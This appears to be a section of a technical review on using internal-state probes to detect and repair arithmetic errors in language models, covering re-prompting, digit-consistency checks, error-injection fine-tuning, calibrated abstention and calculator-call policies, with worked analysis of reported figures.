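A detector that only recognises hard sums can still be useful if acting on its warnings reduces the number of wrong answers. A system can respond to a warning by changing the answer, or by withholding it and using a calculator. Sun et al. and Wen et al. both tried changing answers to addition problems. Experiments on withholding answers have mostly used factual questions.

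### Asking the model to try again

Sun and colleagues reused their 685 word-problem steps from Gemma 2 2B, about half of which were correct. Their detector was a small neural network at layer 25, trained only on bare sums. When it flagged a step, they added a short message after the model's result, repeated the equation up to the equals sign and let the model write a new result.

The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The researchers tried five messages, and the counts below follow from the percentages they report:

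| What the message tells the model | Wrong results repaired, of 178 | Right results kept, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 (11.8 per cent) | 22 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 (11.8 per cent) | 22 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 (10.1 per cent) | 22 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 (9.0 per cent) | 21 |
| There was an error, and a step-by-step calculation follows | 11 (6.2 per cent) | 22 |

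The best messages repaired 21 steps, which adds about 3 percentage points to accuracy on the 685. The first three wordings differ by only three repairs. The last message may have done worst because it introduces a step-by-step calculation, but the repeated equation comes straight after it, so the model has to write the result without working through any steps.

The paper does not report how many errors the detector missed. If exactly half of the steps were wrong, the detector caught about 52 per cent of the errors, and the best message repaired 6 per cent of them. The detector's accuracy would then be about 73 per cent, well below the roughly 85 per cent reported for detectors trained on bare sums, possibly because this trial counted a step as wrong if any digit was wrong, while the detector had learned to judge only the hundreds digit.

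Errors would be rarer in ordinary use, since only 5.9 per cent of the model's correctly formatted steps had a wrong result. At the same detection rates, the detector would flag about 31 of the 59 errors in 1,000 steps, along with 60 correct steps. The best message would fix about four errors, raising accuracy from 94.1 to 94.5 per cent if it made no correct results wrong.

The trial is too small to rule out such damage. A message that spoils 13 per cent of the right results it is applied to would still have a 5 per cent chance of spoiling none out of 22. With 60 false alarms per 1,000 steps, it would spoil eight right results, twice as many as it repaired. The "definitely wrong" message spoiled one of the 22. At that rate, it would spoil about three right results per 1,000 steps and repair about three wrong ones.

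### Why a warning does not supply the answer

The message indicates that the model's result is wrong, but not which digit to change or in which direction. The model has to redo the sum with the same weights and operands.

Gemma repaired 12 per cent of its errors on a second attempt. The figure would be about 71 per cent if Gemma made carry errors as the noise model describes, with a small noise level and fresh noise on each attempt. If *p* is the chance of error on a particular carry, the model predicts that the share of errors repaired is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of *p*, which comes to 1/√2 for any small noise level. Nobody has fitted the noise model to these sums, but the low repair rate suggests that Gemma tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same operands.

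The wrong result also stays in the text, where the model can copy it, as Liu found small models often do.

Wen and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-4B to predict the true digit and compared its prediction with the digit the model was about to write. When the two differed, one method told the model that the step looked incorrect and made it generate the digit again, without giving it the probe's digit. This repaired 0.08 per cent of the wrong digits. Another method inserted the probe's digit directly and repaired 31.73 per cent.

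A model may have more trouble correcting an answer when it is interrupted in the middle of a number than when it is asked to redo a whole equation. Wen and colleagues suggest that the stored states of earlier tokens keep leading the model back to its first calculation. The same message worked somewhat better in two other models, correcting 17.57 per cent of wrong digits in Gemma 3 4B and 8.43 per cent in Qwen3-8B. But it also changed 8.67 per cent of the right digits in Gemma and 6.21 per cent in Qwen, and overall accuracy fell in both.

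### Checking the digit against the raw sum and the carry

Wen and colleagues also built a method that uses the structure of addition. Before the model writes each digit, the method does the following:

1. It takes the final hidden state and decodes two quantities from it. One probe gives the last digit of the column's raw sum, and another estimates the carry potential.
2. It extends the estimated potential by a tolerance *δ* in both directions and rounds every value in this range down. The results are the plausible carries.
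3. It adds each plausible carry to the decoded raw sum. If any of these totals ends in the model's digit, the digit stays.
4. If none does, the method rounds the estimated potential itself down, adds it to the raw sum, and writes the last digit of the total instead.

In the twelve-digit sum where Qwen3-4B wrote a 9 instead of an 8, the column adds up to 18, so the first probe should return 8. The true potential is 0.899. If the second probe estimated it at 0.85 and the tolerance were 0.1, the range would run from 0.75 to 0.95. The only plausible carry would be 0, so the method would replace the 9 with an 8. If the estimate were 0.93, the range would reach 1.03, so a carry of 1 would also be plausible and the method would keep the wrong 9.

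The tolerance lets some errors through to protect correct digits. Suppose the true potential is 1.02 and the model correctly carries 1, but the probe estimates 0.98. With no tolerance, the method would round this down to 0 and replace a correct digit with a wrong one. With a tolerance of 0.1, both carries are plausible, so the method keeps the digit.

The test set contained 1,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, were:

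| Method | Digits right | Whole sums right | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26 | 28.1 | – | – |
| Re-prompting | 79.90 | 26.1 | 0.08 | 99.98 |
| Steering towards a probe's digit | 88.27 | 28.2 | 30.58 | 96.97 |
| Inserting a probe's digit | 89.13 | 30.0 | 31.73 | 97.65 |
| Consistency check, no tolerance | 87.27 | 23.2 | 44.39 | 94.07 |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.05 | 88.87 | 29.0 | 35.51 | 96.75 |
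| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56 | 32.4 | 30.46 | 98.13 |

The repair rates here are shares of all wrong digits, including those a method never flagged. Sun and colleagues' 11.8 per cent is a share of flagged errors only, so it is not directly comparable with these rates.

The figures in the re-prompting row are inconsistent. If 86.26 per cent of the digits start out right, and the method keeps 99.98 per cent of these and repairs 0.08 per cent of the others, the result should be 86.25 per cent, not 79.90. The drop in whole sums is also too large, because losing 20 right sums takes at least 20 spoiled digits, and 0.02 per cent of the right digits is only about two. The 99.98 is probably the mistake, since keeping 92.6 per cent of the right digits would produce the stated accuracy and would be close to the 91.3 and 93.8 per cent for the other two models.

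For the other rows of the table, the same calculation comes within 0.8 points of the stated accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy after the consistency check is about 5 points higher than the repair and keep rates imply. Repairing one digit may prevent later errors, which these rates would not reflect.

With no tolerance, the check repairs the most digits but leaves fewer whole sums right than making no corrections. Changing one digit ruins a right sum, while a sum with two wrong digits needs both repaired. Most of these answers have 11 digits, so if the damage were spread evenly, keeping 94.07 per cent of right digits would preserve only about half of the right sums. Wen and colleagues got the best result with a tolerance of 0.12, at which 33.0 per cent of sums were right.

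Wen and colleagues also broke down the repairs at the fifth digit, where the check fixed 108 of 705 errors (15 per cent). It fixed 96 of the 657 off-by-one errors (15 per cent) and 12 of the 48 others (25 per cent), so it was no better at repairing the off-by-one errors it was designed for. Off-by-one errors made up 89 per cent of the repairs, which Wen and colleagues take as confirmation that the method mainly targets carry errors, but they also made up 93 per cent of all the errors.

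### Who does the correcting

The model does little of the correcting in the consistency check. Two trained probes supply the numbers, ordinary code adds them, and the result overrides the model's choice. The method would be closer to self-correction if the model changed its own answer in response to an internal signal. Zhao and colleagues came closer by switching off a feature and letting the model write the new step itself, but they first had to know what the error was.

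Wen and colleagues see the result mainly as evidence about the model. They argue that a correction based only on internal consistency shows that the model still holds the right information, whereas inserting a probe's digit relies on outside supervision. But the two probes in the consistency check were also trained on outside labels, the true raw sums and carry potentials of 8,000 training sums. Inserting a digit did nearly as well as the check in Qwen3-4B and clearly better in Qwen3-8B, where it raised the share of correct sums from 56.3 to 64.4 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the check with a tolerance of 0.1.

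The gains show that the final hidden state contains information about the true digit that the readout does not use. But the method is of little use for getting sums right, because code that can read the operands can add them exactly.

### Training a model to notice its mistakes

Another approach is to teach the model to stop and correct itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested this in December 2025 on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on four-digit multiplications written out step by step. One version of each model was trained only on correct solutions. In the other version's training data, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the right step. This version learned to produce the admission and the correction, but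 not the wrong step.

The extra training improved accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 per cent. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after their first wrong step and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised 100 per cent of the artificial errors and corrected 99 per cent. It recognised 78 per cent of the real errors, which were made by the version trained only on correct solutions, and corrected 40 per cent. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original wrong step. Gemma 3 1B recognised 83 per cent of the artificial errors but only 20 per cent of the real ones.

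The artificial errors looked much like real ones. For each of 100 real errors per model, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same step, and in 95 to 99 per cent of cases at least one matched the real error exactly. They conclude that the context in which a model makes its mistakes is what matters.

The difficulty of the steps probably explains part of this. Artificial errors fall on randomly chosen steps, most of which the model can calculate, so it can easily correct them once it notices them. Real errors tend to fall on steps that are harder for the model. The researchers also suggest that a model may learn to check a step without learning to use the check to change its calculation. They expect reinforcement learning to work better because it trains a model on its own mistakes, but they did not test this, so their result provides little evidence about large models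 trained that way.

### When abstaining is worth it

If a model can detect an error but not repair it, it can still abstain. Let *p* be the probability that its answer is wrong, *w* the cost of a wrong answer and *a* the cost of abstaining, which may be the price of a calculator call. Answering has an expected cost of *pw*, so abstaining is cheaper when

*p* > *a*/*w*

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a calculator call, the model should use the calculator whenever the risk of error is above 2 per cent.

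The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2 per cent of the answers given a risk of 2 per cent really are wrong. A detector trained on balanced data will be badly calibrated in ordinary use, because it has learned that half of all answers are wrong. For a base rate *b*, the correction is

odds in use = odds on balanced data × *b*/(1 − *b*)

Suppose a detector puts the risk of an error at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 per cent of answers are wrong in actual use, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the real risk is about 8 per cent. To act whenever the real risk exceeds 2 per cent, the system should act on any score above 67 per cent.

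AUROC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on how a detector ranks answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) calibrated GPT-4o on factual questions by dividing its output scores by 4.1. With two possible answers, that would turn a probability of 99 per cent into 75 per cent. The AUROC was 0.90 before and after calibration.

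Small risks add up over the digits of an answer, as they do over close carries. If each of 11 digits has a 2 per cent risk of being wrong when the digits before it are right, the risk for the whole answer is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20 per cent. The average risk per digit has to stay below 0.47 per cent to keep the total below 5 per cent. A detector therefore needs to be well calibrated for very small risks, and a test on balanced data barely measures that calibration.

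Multiplying average digit accuracies can overstate the chance of a wrong answer when errors cluster in the same sums. Qwen3-4B got 86.26 per cent of digits right. If its errors were independent, it would get about 20 per cent of 11-digit answers entirely right, but it got 28.1 per cent right.

### Experiments on abstention

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's internal confidence affects its decision to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. To find a direction for confidence, they compared the model's hidden states when it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with its hidden states when it preferred one only slightly. At full strength, steering the model towards low confidence led it to abstain on 66.5 per cent of the questions, while steering it towards high confidence led it to abstain on 7.0 per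 cent.

The size of the effect partly follows from the method, because the researchers defined the direction by the model's preference for answering over abstaining. The accuracy figures show how well the model used confidence to choose which questions to skip. It got 59.2 per cent of its answers right when it abstained most and 53.7 per cent when it abstained least. It therefore got about 51 per cent of the additional answers right, so it had been skipping many questions it could answer.

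GPT-4o made a similar trade-off without steering. It got 63.7 per cent of 1,000 questions right when it had to answer. When the prompt allowed it to abstain and urged caution, it got 30.0 per cent right and 13.4 per cent wrong, and abstained on the other 566 questions. It therefore gave 229 fewer wrong answers. Under the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about 40 per cent as bad as a wrong answer.

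A system can also use a probe to decide when to steer the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried this with factual questions on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They first steered the models towards "unknown" on every question. This raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors it made consistently. If arithmetic errors behave the same way, steering would add few abstentions on sums that a model gets wrong every time.

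Sadeghi and Becker then steered only the questions that a probe flagged. They decided in advance that this should keep at least 80 per cent of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and at least halve the number of right answers lost. Selecting questions with the probe met both conditions only in Qwen3.5 9B. Selecting them by the uncertainty of the model's first output token met both only in Llama 3.1 8B, so neither signal was better across all three models. For the same number of right answers lost, though, steering only the questions selected by the probe produced more useful abstentions in every model than steering every question.

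They also found that the direction that best detects a property is usually not the best one for changing it. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference between average hidden states. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists other failures of steering, including a finding by Zur and colleagues that steering stops working once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its hidden states still encode uncertainty.

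*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) combines correction and abstention in one method. The method sets the direction and strength of steering for each case, and abstains when no confident correction is possible. Hedström and colleagues report that it works across diverse datasets and model families, but it is a general method and not a test of arithmetic. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker contain no arithmetic.

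### When to call a calculator

The simplest policy uses no internal signal and calls a calculator whenever the numbers are large. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes setting the limit by the model's zero-error horizon, the largest size *n* for which it solves every problem up to that size, with a fixed prompt and no randomness. Without tools, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 but answered 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. Long multiplication adds 254 and 10160, and dropping the carry from the tens column of that sum gives 10314.

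Sato suggests treating problems beyond the horizon as a warning sign in critical work. The horizon is only a rough guide because it depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the prompt.

The horizon is also a very cautious limit. Qwen2.5-72B had a horizon of 42 and made 141 errors on the 9,801 products of numbers up to 99. Calling a calculator for every product beyond the horizon would catch all 141 errors, but it would take 8,037 calls, only 18 per cent fewer than calling it every time. There would be 56 unnecessary calls for each error caught.

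A detector could be much more selective. Take the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector with 90 per cent accuracy. If a calculator call costs 1 and always gives the right result, and a wrong answer costs *w*, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Calls | Wrong answers left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 100 | 100*w* |
| Call when the detector flags a sum | 1,080 | 10 | 1,080 + 10*w* |
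| Always call | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Using the detector is the best option when avoiding a wrong answer is worth between 12 and 892 calculator calls. With 72 per cent accuracy, the best result on Gemma's free-form reasoning, the range narrows to between about 40 and 256 calls. If avoiding an error is worth more than that, it is better to call the calculator every time, and if it is worth less, the errors are not worth preventing. A detector with many false alarms can therefore still be useful, because an unnecessary calculator call does not spoil a right answer, as an unnecessary correction can.

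Real systems may do worse than this table suggests. Sato notes that a model with a calculator can still misjudge whether to call it, or make a mistake when using the result. The model may work out small products itself, or avoid calls to save space in a long solution. Sato measured models without tools, so the paper does not show how common these failures are.

None of these studies gives a model long sums and a calculator and uses a probe to select which sums to send to it. In such a trial, the probe would have to beat the simpler options of calling the calculator every time and calling it whenever the operands contain more than a set number of close carries.
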